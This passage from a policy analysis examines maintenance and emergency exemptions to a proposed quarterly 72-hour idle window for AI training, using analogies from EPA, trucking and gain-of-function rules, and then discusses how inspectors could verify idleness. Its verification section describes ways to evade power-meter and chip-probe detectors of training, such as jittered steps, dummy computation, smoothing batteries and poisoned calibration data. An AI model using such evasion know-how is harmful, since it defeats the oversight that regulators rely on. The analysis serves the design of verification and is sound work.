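The two kinds of maintenance exemption carry very different risks. One lets an operator do certain work during an idle window, such as testing chips, and does little harm if the list of permitted work is short. The other counts repair time towards the required 72 hours, which would make the example rule almost entirely ineffective.

### Work during a window

Most maintenance needs no exemption under the example rule, which forbids only training. Technicians can fix pumps, replace memory, install security updates and restart servers. The operator can copy checkpoints to other storage and confirm that the copies are readable. The rule should stop it from averaging several checkpoints into a new model, however, because that changes the weights without a training run. Cooling must keep running for the chips that serve customers. A rule that cut the power would need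 many more exceptions, covering cooling, storage, fire protection and security systems.

Hardware tests are harder to exempt, because some of the best ones are training runs. A faulty chip can return a wrong answer without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how such faults affect training, explains that heavy training can expose defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would miss. Meta traced six training interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, and Google estimated that it met one such error every week or two while training its Gemini models.

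Meta's test for faulty servers imitates the training that those faults disrupt. Salpekar and colleagues describe how engineers train a model on a single server, using the same data each time and switching off the usual sources of randomness. Two runs should then produce identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs from the others is probably faulty. On the 32,000-GPU job, the team traced 37 interruptions with numerical causes to only seven servers, and some of the searches took days.

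An outside observer would see chips at full load and a checkpoint at the end, and could reasonably call this training. The example rule also counts it as training, because the weights change. Unlike in ordinary training, nobody wants the weights afterwards. Inspectors can't see what an operator intends, but they can check where a test runs and what model and data it uses. Meta's test stays within one server, while a frontier run links thousands. The test should work equally well on a public model with public data. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a server with eight of them completes about 8 × 10^20 operations in 72 hours, less than a ten-thousandth of the European Union's threshold.

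Network tests need many servers to exchange data at once, so a limit of one server would rule them out. But the operator can run these tests without a model by sending meaningless numbers through the same cables and switches, which leaves every weight unchanged.

### Counting repairs as idle time

Large training runs stop often. Meta's Llama 3 run, which the company described in 2024, used 16,384 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. Meta still trained for more than 90% of the time because its software recovered automatically.

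Training runs on bigger clusters are still interrupted several times a day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the Llama 3 run had about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Salpekar and colleagues report a lower rate of 2.3 on the 32,000-GPU job, but that job used twice as many servers, so it was still interrupted about nine times a day.

A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so Meta's loss of 3 to 5% on that job comes to between 66 and 110 hours. A company that could count those hours towards the example rule would owe at most six more hours of idling, and usually none. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, kept a 9,600-GPU job productive for 97% of three months, losing about 66 hours. At 100,000 GPUs, a job loses 20% of its time even with Meta's improved method, which is 438 hours a quarter, or six times what the example rule requires.

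Much of this time does not involve repairs. *Leto* (2026), a paper on faster recovery, cites a survey of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which engineers fixed 22.7% of failures by restarting on the same hardware. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, the figure was 73%. If repair time earned credit, a company would have an incentive to call every stall a repair and diagnose it slowly. A regulator could hardly check each claim, given the number of failures. In the three months of the 9,600-GPU job, ByteDance's software recorded 38,236 failures that produced an error signal and 5,948 that did not.

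Credit would be even easier to earn if the rule counted idle chips instead of idle sites. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper on training with newly introduced chips, notes that one six-hour recovery leaves a 2,048-chip job idle for more than 12,000 chip-hours. Twelve such recoveries in a quarter, about one a week, would idle every chip for 72 hours.

The word "consecutive" in the example rule blocks most of this, but a separate clause giving credit for repairs could override it. Such a clause would also reward bad maintenance, because a company that made its cluster more reliable would owe more idle time than one that left broken machines in place.

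Operators should still be free to schedule repairs for the window, and most would. Server maintenance caused 6.2% of the interruptions on Meta's 32,000-GPU job. If those interruptions took as long as the average one, moving all of them into the window would save between four and seven hours a quarter. The company would then still lose at least 65 hours of training during the 72-hour window, so the rule would keep about nine-tenths of its effect.

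### The rule for backup generators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already has a maintenance exemption for emergency generators, which many data centers own. These generators, most of which burn diesel, are exempt from the pollution limits that apply to other engines as long as their owners use them mainly in emergencies. The current rule, eCFR's *How do I demonstrate continuous compliance with the emission limitations*, sets no limit on hours in an emergency. It caps maintenance and testing at 100 hours a year, and allows only tests that a government body, the manufacturer, the vendor, the grid operator or the engine's insurer recommends. Owners may use up to 50 of those hours for other purposes, but generally not to earn money from the grid.

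An owner who needs more testing time can ask the EPA for it, or keep records showing that official standards require it. If an owner breaks the limits, the engine loses the exemption and must meet all the requirements for ordinary engines. According to the text that the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, owners must log running hours from a meter that can't be reset and record what made each emergency run an emergency. The meter records only how long the engine ran, so the rule still depends on the owner's account of why it ran.

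Pressure on the rule has come mainly from owners who wanted to use their generators for other purposes. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, recounts the history in *Delaware Department of Natural Resources and Environmental Control v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2015). In 2004 the EPA allowed 50 hours a year outside emergencies. By 2008 it feared owners would sell power during those hours, so it prohibited such sales. In 2010 it allowed 15 hours for "demand response", in which customers draw less from the grid in return for payment or to avoid high prices. After requests to reconsider that limit, the EPA raised it to 100 hours in 2013.

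The court struck down the 100 hours because the agency had not answered a serious objection. Critics argued that generators without pollution controls could undercut ordinary power plants, leading investors to build fewer plants and making shortages more common. A witness from the power company PSEG predicted that "the number of so-called 'emergencies' is going to go up". The agency had also misread its main evidence. PJM required backup resources to be available for 60 hours a year, but owners could combine several engines to meet that requirement, so no single engine needed that many hours.

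The ruling did not change the maintenance allowance, and the dispute moved to other categories. On 1 May 2025, ten years after the ruling, EPA (2025) told data centers that certain engines could run for up to 50 hours a year outside emergencies to supply power. Sidley's *EPA Clarifies Rules for Backup Generator Use* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the guidance as non-binding but flexible. The underlying rule allows this use only when the local grid operator calls on the engine to prevent a local failure such as a voltage collapse.

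In the spring and summer of 2026, the Department of Energy issued orders under which data centers could be required to run their generators in extreme heat, as a last resort before grid operators declared a Level 3 energy emergency. EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers* counts this as emergency use, so it has no limit on hours, although it requires a federal order. The 2013 rule had allowed up to 100 hours of running from Level 2, a similar stage of a shortage, and the court would not accept even that without better reasons.

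An idle-window rule would face the same pressure, since an hour of "testing" on thousands of chips is valuable if it can double as training. The generator rule suggests capping the hours, letting someone other than the operator decide which tests are necessary, and withdrawing the exemption from operators that exceed the cap. It also shows that a maintenance cap achieves little if operators can relabel the same work as an emergency.

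### Startups, shutdowns and malfunctions

Factories and power plants often pollute more than their permits allow while starting up, shutting down or breaking down. In the 1970s the EPA decided that this was not a violation as long as the owner tried to keep the pollution low. In 1994 it extended the exemption to its standards for hazardous air pollutants, but required each plant to write a plan for these periods and follow it. A state agency had to approve the plan, and the public could read it.

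The D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2008) describes how the EPA then removed the safeguards. In 2002 it took the plans out of the plants' permits, so nobody had to approve them. In 2003 it made members of the public submit a specific request to see a plan, and in 2006 it stopped requiring plants to follow their plans at all. The agency had introduced the plans to avoid a "blanket exemption", and the court concluded that removing the safeguards had created one. The judges voted two to one to strike down the exemption because the law requires some standard for hazardous pollutants to apply at all times.

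The best evidence of overuse comes from Texas, where plants must report these events within 24 hours and the state publishes the reports immediately. Hollingsworth, Konisky and Zirogiannis (2022), in *Excess emissions*, count more than 3,400 events a year there. Only about 10% of the plants' explanations mention storms, floods or similar weather. In a typical year 56% of companies report no excess emissions, and the worst offenders tend to stay the same. Plants in the top 5% for excess pollution relative to routine pollution between 2006 and 2012 were still, on average, in the 81st percentile between 2013 and 2019. A Grist analysis published by The Texas Tribune (2023) estimated that Texas companies had released about 1.1 billion pounds of pollution beyond their permits since 2002.

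The same plants keep having the most breakdowns, so bad luck probably isn't the main cause, even allowing for some plants being harder to run than others. But these figures don't show that 90% of the events were avoidable, because a well-maintained valve can still fail on a calm day. Hollingsworth and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has measured whether stricter enforcement would reduce the number of events.

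Industry argues that some excess pollution is unavoidable however carefully a company runs its plant, because pollution controls often can't work fully while a unit is starting up, and sudden failures happen. The D.C. Circuit (2025) accepted that controls sometimes fail in emergencies when it restored the "emergency affirmative defense", which the EPA had abolished in 2023. This defense lets a company escape liability by proving that a sudden, reasonably unforeseeable event beyond its control caused the excess. As Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Restores Emergency Affirmative Defense for Title V Permit Holders* explains, the judges distinguished the defense from an exemption, which removes the pollution limit for a time. The defense leaves the limit in force and only protects the company from liability for breaking it.

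A third ruling also favored industry. In 2015 the EPA told 36 states to remove exemptions for these periods from their air-quality plans. It relaxed that position in 2020 and restored it in 2021. In March 2024 the D.C. Circuit, again by two votes to one, overturned most of the demand because the agency had not shown that limits in state plans needed to apply continuously. Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Largely Vacates EPA State Implementation Plan Call* (2024) notes that plants in states with such provisions may now have more flexibility.

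The EPA formally restored the emergency defense in May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EPA Reinstates Title V Emergency Affirmative Defense Provision* (2026). The agency says this protects companies that act in good faith, but the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Restores Emergency Related Affirmative Defense for Exceeding Emissions Limits* warns that it weakens their incentive to control pollution. In June the EPA dropped its demands on six jurisdictions, but four state agencies still have to revise their plans, according to a timeline in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Power Plant Startup, Shutdown, and Malfunction Rule*. Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 ruling revived the exemption the court struck down in 2008.

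Industry's argument is much weaker for AI training, because a malfunction that can make a refinery pollute more nearly always makes a cluster train less. The main exception is software that automatically restarts a crashed job during an idle period. A defense would suit that case better than an exemption, because the restart would remain a breach and the operator would have to prove that it was unforeseeable and that staff ended the job promptly. An operator could use the defense only once for the same fault, since the fault would be foreseeable the next time.

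### A narrow exemption

A workable exemption would cover only hardware tests that count as training. The table sorts the common kinds of work using limits that, like the example rule, are illustrative.

| Work during a window | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Repairs, cooling, security updates, server restarts | Allowed without notice |
| Copying and checking checkpoints | Allowed, but not combining their weights |
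| Network tests with meaningless data | Allowed with a week's notice |
| Training tests on a single server | Allowed with a week's notice, up to two hours per server |
| Training tests across several servers | Must wait until the window ends |
| Trial runs of new training software | Must wait until the window ends |

A limit of two hours per server in each window allows each server eight hours of testing a year. If the operator could test no more than 5% of its servers at once, it would need 40 hours to test them all, well within the 72-hour window. Even if the operator misused every permitted hour, it would recover only 2.8% of the idle time.

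Operators should not be able to transfer hours between servers. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 servers, and pooling their allowances would let the operator run about 350 of them, with some 2,800 chips, for the whole window, which is enough to train a small language model. Operators could also disguise thousands of small experiments as separate two-hour tests, so each test should use a program from the regulator's list, with a public model and public data. The operator would keep the hardware test result and delete the weights.

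The week's notice would name the servers and the tests. According to the Environmental Integrity Project (2023), Texas treats even planned maintenance as a reportable event if a malfunction causes much more pollution than expected. Similarly, a test that overran its notice could count as unauthorised training. The log should record each test automatically, including its start, end, server and program, and reach the regulator within a day. Publishing the log would let outsiders notice a site that always seems to need the maximum. The legislature should write the cap and the log into the law itself, because the EPA was able to remove its safeguards from the pollution exemption by amending its own rules.

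Companies would get no credit for unplanned failures. Suppose a site breaks down two days before a window and comes back a day after the window opens. The two days before the window don't count towards it, and training can't resume until the 72 hours are over. If a fire closes a site for a month that includes a window, the company owes no further idle time, because it did no training during those 72 hours. If a site breaks down halfway through a window, the window still ends on schedule, even if technicians spend the rest of it making repairs.

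Legislators could simplify the rule by dropping the exemption for training tests. The operator would then test every server at once when the window ended, which would take two hours a quarter, plus the time needed to replace faulty ones. Losing those eight hours a year is worthwhile, because the rule would then forbid all training during a window and leave inspectors no exceptions to argue about.

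## The emergency exemption

Legislators could drop the maintenance exemption without much harm, but an emergency exemption would be much harder to do without. Nobody can list every crisis in advance, and a government that couldn't lawfully suspend the rule would probably ignore it in a serious crisis. The emergency exemption also has to be drafted more carefully, because a company that invents an emergency could train through the whole idle window, while one that abuses a hardware test gains only two hours per server.

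Legislators have to make five choices: which events qualify, who declares them, how long the exemption lasts, what may run, and whether the operator must make up the missed idle time. The last choice affects the other four. If the operator has to stop for another 72 hours soon afterwards, an emergency only postpones the idle period, and the operator gains very little from a false claim. Without that requirement, the operator gains three days of training from every successful claim.

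### Which emergencies need training

Few emergencies would require an exemption from the example rule, because inference could continue. During a cyberattack, a company could use its finished models to find the flaw, write a patch and test it, as OpenAI did with its agents in September. The company would need an exemption only if it had to change the model itself, perhaps because attackers had found a way to make it reveal customers' data.

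In an epidemic, scientists could run existing models on the genome of a new virus throughout the idle period. They might also want to train a model on the first laboratory results, but many specialised biology models are small enough to train at a site below the threshold. A large model takes weeks or months to train, so a three-day delay would seldom determine whether it was ready in time.

National defense is probably the best case for an exemption. In a war, the enemy might change its jamming or its drones within days, and the armed forces might need to retrain a model just as quickly. Even then, they would be adapting an existing model, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model.

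Anyone asking for an exemption should have to show that models that are already trained can't do the work, that no site outside the idle rule can do it, and that waiting until the idle period ends would cause serious harm. The exemption should cover a named job rather than a whole site, because otherwise a company could use one urgent job to justify keeping 100,000 chips training.

### When truck drivers may exceed their hours

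The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) limits how many hours American truck drivers can work before they must rest. eCFR's *Automatic relief from regulations* lets drivers giving "direct assistance" exceed those limits, without applying to anyone, once an authorised official declares an emergency. The amount of relief depends on who made the declaration.

| Who declares the emergency | What drivers are excused from | Longest automatic relief |
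|---|---|---|
| The president | Most federal truck-safety rules | 30 days |
| A governor or FMCSA | Limits on hours | 14 days under the 2023 rule, 30 under the 2026 rule |
| A governor, for a shortage of home heating fuel | Most federal truck-safety rules | 30 days, renewable twice |
| A local official | Limits on hours | 5 days |
| A police officer who requests a tow truck | Limits on hours | 24 hours |

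The relief ends early if the emergency does. It also ends for any driver who picks up ordinary cargo or whose company sends the truck elsewhere for normal business. The driver may return with an empty truck, but one who asks for immediate rest must first get at least 10 consecutive hours off duty. Afterward, drivers don't have to make up all the rest they missed, but they may not drive commercially again until they satisfy the normal limits.

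FMCSA also tries to stop companies from using emergency exemptions for ordinary business. A January 2026 declaration excluded routine deliveries and long-term rebuilding (Gallagher, *FMCSA issues massive 40-state winter storm waiver*). The relief, which the agency later extended to 20 February, also excluded mixed loads with only a token amount of emergency supplies (The Trucker, *FMSCA extends 40 state HOS waiver due to winter weather*). An AI company might similarly try to get an exemption for a training run it already wanted to do by adding some epidemic data.

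The longest waiver began on 13 March 2020, for drivers carrying coronavirus relief. FMCSA extended and changed it many times before letting it expire on 15 October 2022, according to Land Line's *FMCSA’s COVID-19 emergency declaration expires without extension* (2022). It lasted 31 months, although a presidential declaration gives only 30 days of automatic relief.

By then the waiver covered livestock, groceries and fuel as well as vaccines, tests and disinfectant. FMCSA reported in the Federal Register (2022) that carriers were using it mainly for groceries and livestock. Its use for medical supplies and sanitation equipment had fallen by almost half between October 2021 and July 2022. Restocking shops may well have been an important use throughout, but FMCSA knew little about how carriers had used the waiver in its first year and a half, because it did not require monthly reports until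 its extension of 31 August 2021.

Land Line also reports that the agency knew of only two crashes involving drivers working under the waiver, neither of which caused a serious injury. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association took this as evidence that drivers would not abuse more flexible hours. The evidence is weak because the agency could count only the crashes it knew about, and it later admitted its data were too limited for a proper safety analysis.

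If the pandemic had suspended quarterly three-day idle windows for about two and a half years, each operator would have owed ten windows, or 30 days. A regulator would probably not insist on a month without training just as the economy was recovering. It would be better if each exemption covered a single window and the operator made up the time within 30 days of the emergency's end. An operator that still owed a window when the next one began would serve both together, for a total of six days.

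### How the truck rules changed

FMCSA's *Clarification to the applicability of emergency exemptions* (2023) restricted the automatic relief under a governor's emergency declaration to the limits on driving hours, and shortened it from 30 days to 14. Until then, a declaration had suspended most truck-safety rules, including those on vehicle inspections and driving while ill. FMCSA reasoned that a driver taking supplies to a disaster usually needs longer hours but has no need to skip an inspection.

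The agency also thought governors were declaring emergencies too freely. One declaration covered all interstate shipments in December, to help increase the supply of toys and other goods for Christmas. Another covered gasoline, to encourage people to travel after the pandemic. The new definition generally excludes inflation, strikes, driver shortages and other market conditions, unless they cause an immediate threat to human life and an official declares an emergency.

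Several industry groups objected that FMCSA had no evidence that the old exemptions had made roads less safe. The agency conceded that it had no figures showing this, but argued that safety rules should stay in force unless someone could show a need to lift them. A regulator of AI training idle periods would have to rely on the same argument, since there is no record of accidents during exempted training.

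Fourteen days proved too short for some disasters. FMCSA explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the responses to a bridge collapse in Baltimore, wildfires in the West and hurricanes in North Carolina had all lasted longer. It had sometimes decided on an extension only just before the relief expired, so drivers could not be sure they would be allowed to finish their work. Montana asked for 30 more days the day it declared a flood emergency in December 2025 and apparently had no answer by early February, according to The Truckers Report's *FMCSA proposes extending state emergency exemptions 30 days* (2026). Land Line's *FMCSA finalizes emergency relief rule* (2026) reports that the agency published a final rule on 5 October 2026 that restores the 30 days. The agency had not proposed changing the narrower scope.

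Slow decisions would be an even bigger problem for idle windows, because an answer that took three days would be useless. The regulator could let an operator start an emergency job as soon as it filed a notice, then rule on the claim within 12 hours. If the regulator refused the claim, the operator would have to stop the job, delete the new weights and make up the lost idle time, so it would keep nothing from a false claim.

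The tighter definition didn't prevent FMCSA from granting relief for economic reasons. In September 2026, *US temporarily eases curb on working hours for fuel truck drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the agency had given fuel drivers a 90-day waiver after diesel reached a record $6.29 a gallon. The waiver let them work up to 16 hours in a 24-hour period instead of 14. The agency said it was acting "in anticipation" of a need for more flexibility. During a fertilizer shortage earlier in the year, FMCSA had waived both the limits on hours and the requirement to record them electronically.

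These waivers apparently used a separate legal power that the 2023 definition does not restrict. An idle-window law should have only one way to get an exemption, because if there are several, applicants will choose the easiest. Exempt operators should still have to keep a log, because it would show what they trained.

FMCSA has also refused a request from the National Propane Gas Association, which wanted relief from several limits every winter, from 15 December to 15 March. The agency decided in *Hours of Service of Drivers* that this would make the roads less safe. A need that returns every year is also hard to call an emergency. AI companies will have product releases, deadlines and chip shortages every quarter, and none of these should qualify.

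### Exceptions to the pause on virus research

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that could make them more contagious or deadly. The pause covered influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It is a closer parallel to an AI pause than the truck rules, because it stopped research that some people considered dangerous in itself.

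Under the National Institutes of Health (NIH) document *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the head of the agency funding a project could exempt it if the work was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". Agency heads decided case by case, according to the Congressional Research Service. NIH, the main government funder of medical research, made the decision for many projects.

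The US pause on funding high-risk virus research affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said that 10 of these had received exceptions over the following years, all for work on flu or MERS (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Nearly half is a lot for a test that requires urgent necessity. The number of exceptions can't show whether officials applied the test generously or the pause covered useful work that should never have been included.

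If regulators exempted training runs at the same rate and nobody made up the missed idle time, the idle share under the example rule would fall from 3.3% to about 1.7%. By the earlier formula, this would reduce the delay from 7.6 days to about 4.

Critics of the research feared that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic. Scientific American reported when the pause began that Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, wanted an objective way to assess each project's risk. He thought officials should also ask whether a study would contribute enough to public health to justify the risk and the money, which could otherwise pay for safer research. This test is stricter than urgency alone because it compares the work with the alternatives.

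Defenders argued that the experiments show how pandemic viruses evolve, which helps scientists watch for dangerous strains and prepare treatments. They could also point out that none of the widely reported laboratory accidents of 2014 had involved gain-of-function work. The minutes of the government's biosecurity advisers, NSABB (2014), mention the Ebola outbreak then under way in West Africa as a reminder of why dangerous germs need to be studied.

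The government expected its advisers to finish within about a year, but the pause lasted more than three. It ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework for reviewing such projects (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)). Experts welcomed this, although some said it left important questions open, such as how to publish the results responsibly, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. The pause's length made exceptions much easier to justify, because stopping work on a vaccine or an animal model for three years can do real harm, while few projects would suffer as much from a three-day stop.

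The main weakness of the exception was that the head of an agency had to judge whether a project the agency had already chosen to fund was necessary, and the clause did not require anyone outside to agree. Similarly, a defense ministry that wanted an AI model might also be the body that declared the emergency. The ministry should apply for the exemption, and the regulator that enforces the idle periods should decide. It should publish at least the company's name, the number of chips and the reason in general terms, even if the details are secret.

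### Emergencies that call for a stop

An electricity shortage is a reason for a data center to stop, so it calls for an order to stop rather than an exemption from idling. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, creates powers to issue such orders. The powers apply mainly to sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. That threshold is enough power for at most about 107,000 chips at 700 watts each.

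Sites of that size that connect after 31 December 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility cut their power when the state's grid operator, ERCOT, has to order blackouts. The law exempts industrial plants and gas facilities that the state considers critical. If a site has backup generators that can supply at least half of its demand, ERCOT may also direct it, after reasonable notice, to use them or reduce its load. A separate voluntary program would pay large sites to cut their demand with at least 24 hours' notice.

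The law leaves many details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which divided the work into separate proceedings on connection standards, demand forecasts, sites that share a power plant, and the paid reductions. The commission's rules determine much of what operators will have to do.

This arrangement has two advantages over the gain-of-function exception. ERCOT has no stake in what a data center is computing, and it can measure a power shortage. A regulator deciding whether a training job is urgent has much less evidence to use.

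A power cut doesn't necessarily stop training, since a site with enough generators can continue its whole run. Time under a grid order should therefore not count as idle time. If forecasters expect a severe freeze or heatwave, the regulator could bring a site's next idle window forward, provided the site stops training for the full 72 hours. The shutdown would help the grid without adding to the company's idle time. If a shortage arrives as a window is ending, the site should wait for the grid operator's permission before raising its load, but it should need no other permission to restart.

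An AI system that is out of control should be shut down. The power to order a shutdown belongs in a separate law, but such an order must override the emergency exemption. A company permitted to train during an idle period would still have to obey it.

### Claims that are hard to judge

Large training runs already recover from frequent crashes, so an operator's claim that stopping would ruin a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars is difficult to believe. If the latest checkpoint turns out to be corrupt just as the window opens, the operator could return to an earlier one, as Anthropic did in February. The rule could delay the window's start and end by an hour to allow time to save a readable checkpoint, but a lost checkpoint should not justify an exemption.

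A safety fix that needs training is a better reason for an exemption. Suppose a company discovers during an idle period that criminals can use its model to break into hospital computers. It can withdraw the model, block the dangerous requests or go back to an earlier version, none of which requires training. Retraining would be necessary only if those measures failed or if withdrawing the model would endanger people.

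The rule could then allow fine-tuning on up to 1% of the site's chips. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1,000 chips running for the whole window could do about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the European Union's threshold. This should be enough for most urgent repairs, though not for repeating a large reinforcement-learning run. The company should start from the released model, change only what the repair requires, and use the result only to replace that model. It should also have to restrict the faulty version until the repair is ready, so that carelessly releasing a model doesn't become a way to get training time.

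Hospitals that depend on a model served from a covered site need no exemption under the example rule, because their service continues. They would need one under a rule that cut the power, unless the company could serve them from another site. In that case, the exemption should cover only the machines that serve hospitals and other essential users. Otherwise, a company could sign up one hospital at each site and never have to shut any site down.

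The hardest claim to judge would be that a foreign rival's new model has created a national security emergency. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model better than any American one the day before an idle period begins, and the president says it would be too dangerous for American companies to stop training. The evidence might be secret, and a regulator would find it very hard to refuse an exemption.

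Three days would rarely matter when a rival releases a new model. The whole rule delays a company by about a week, and moving one window saves none of that time if the company has to make up the idle days later. Rivals release models so often that if each release counted as an emergency, American companies might never have to stop training. But if someone used a rival's model in an attack, the government could request an exemption for the specific training needed to defend against it.

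The claim is more plausible if AI is improving so quickly that a lead of a few days could be decisive. But that is also when supporters of slower development would most want companies to stop. One official's reading of the word "emergency" should not settle a disagreement that serious. The president could be allowed to postpone a single window for the whole industry, but would have to report the reasons to Congress within a week. Any further postponement for the same reason should require a vote.

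## How idleness could be checked

Exemptions and restart dates matter only if a regulator would detect unauthorized training. When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, outsiders had little evidence of what was running beyond the companies' own statements. How much more an inspector could verify depends mainly on how the law defines "idle."

### What an inspector has to prove

If the law requires operators to cut the power, the inspector has to show that no electricity reaches the chips. A technician can open the breakers and seal them, and a meter between the chips and any generators or batteries will confirm that no current is flowing. Chips can't calculate without current, so the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the software.

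If the chips stay on but do no AI work, the inspector has to show that they draw only the small amount of power an idle chip needs. That is still fairly easy, unless the law lets operators run weather forecasts or other ordinary calculations on them.

The example rule is much harder to check. Thousands of chips may serve customers for the whole 72 hours, and the inspector has to show that none of this activity changed a model's weights. Under the stricter wording suggested earlier, the inspector would also have to show that none of it produced attempts for use in reinforcement learning.

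No measurement can prove that a site did no training, and the treaty proposals don't require such proof. Scher and Thiergart want to establish only that a data center carried out no large training run, and Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 10^22 operations unmonitored. The example rule bans training of any size, so the regulator would have to decide how much undetected training to tolerate. If it chose 10^22 operations, 100,000 H100s at the speed assumed earlier would exceed the limit in about four minutes. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the site throughout the window.

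### Reading the power supply

A regulator can measure power use by clamping its own meter to a supply cable, without trusting the operator's software. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange corrections to the model. Power use drops by about 30% during each exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference usually lacks this rhythm because requests arrive and finish at different times.

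*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for this rhythm and tests it on simulated data centers. Because a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or develop faults, the detector splits the power record into overlapping 16-second pieces and looks for a frequency that stands out in each piece and changes only gradually between pieces. From five minutes of data, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of sites without one. This required a meter that took at least two readings a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, the detector found only about a third of the runs.

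A 72-hour window contains 864 five-minute periods, so a 1% error rate would give an honest site eight or nine false alarms on average. The researchers combined the evidence over a day, which reduced false alarms to 3 in 2,000 simulated days.

The researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip site, and their model may not fit the largest runs. Their detector searched for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, but each training step on Meta's 100,000-chip cluster takes about 20 seconds, or 0.05 cycles a second. Shorter cycles within a step might still be visible. The researchers say a verifier could also search for slower rhythms by using longer pieces of the record.

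An operator who knows about the meter can make the rhythm of training harder to detect by varying the amount of work in each step. The most successful disguise escaped detection for a full day in 13% of simulated runs, and in nearly all of those, longer monitoring with the same test would not have detected the training. But the disguise makes training less efficient. In a small experiment, a model trained this way needed 93% more compute to reach the same quality. At that rate, three days of forbidden training would achieve about as much as a day and a half of normal training.

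A steady power reading doesn't rule out training either, because operators may remove the rhythm to protect the grid. They can run dummy calculations during the gaps, or install batteries that charge during each exchange and discharge while the chips calculate. A site may then draw full power while some of its chips do nothing useful. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, raising the power used during the gaps did not hide training, but they did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. They suggest putting a second meter between the battery and the chips or on the battery itself, since its charging would follow the same rhythm.

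Total electricity use is a poor guide to how much work the chips did. The same three researchers, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), calculate how much hidden work the electricity budget would allow:

most hidden work = ((a − b) × D + S) ÷ c

D is the number of operations the operator declares, and a and b are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use. S is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and c is the least energy a hidden operation could use. As an invented example, suppose a is 1.5, b is 1, c is 0.5 and S is zero. An operator that runs the declared work as efficiently as possible could then hide one operation for each one it declares.

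The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied to Nvidia's A100 chips, hidden work could in the worst case equal 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a less precise format that runs twice as fast. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The inspector could reduce the figure to 5.9% only with extra information, such as the results of re-running the declared work under observed conditions. A meter may therefore reveal the pattern of training, but an inspector can't use it to put a useful upper limit on the amount of computing.

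### Probes on individual chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update to the weights, which causes a brief dip in power.

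They also disguised training in four ways, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The classifier still detected at least 99% of three kinds of disguised training. It detected only 48% to 88% of the fourth kind, which mixed updates to a small part of the model with a lot of inference. Adding a test for the dip raised the detection rate for that kind to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learns only what permitted work looks like and flags everything else. This approach suits an idle window because little work is permitted then. After learning from recordings of an idle chip and of inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

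One alarm is too few to establish an error rate, but if that rate were typical, 100,000 chips would produce more than 800,000 false alarms in 72 hours. Inspectors would therefore have to look for alarms on many connected chips at once. A company would also need new recordings whenever it changed its inference software. Kimpson's tests used a model with 168 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

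The recordings used to set the detector's alarm level are a weak point. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the original 340 samples, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in a routine check. Inspectors should therefore control what the chips run during recording.

None of these methods reveals why a model is producing an answer, so answers generated and saved for later reinforcement learning would still pass as inference.

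Detailed measurements can also expose company secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used similar signals to recover models' designs and weights, and that researchers have reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A site-level meter taking a few readings a second should reveal much less. If regulators fitted probes to individual chips, a sealed device could analyse the signal on site and send out only alarms.

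### Counting chips and finding undeclared sites

A regulator can start counting chips almost immediately because the method needs little new technology. Inspectors compare serial numbers with purchase records, and cameras show whether anyone removes equipment. Scher and Thiergart consider this feasible now if inspectors can enter the data centers. The company has to reveal how much capacity it owns, which competitors would like to know, but it doesn't have to reveal what it is training.

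Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing. A seal doesn't either, unless it is on a rack that is switched off or a network socket that should stay unused. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods might apply to AI. The agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear technology to military use. The comparison is useful for keeping track of equipment, but less so for checking an idle window, because a chip that an inspector counted in the morning can be training by the afternoon.

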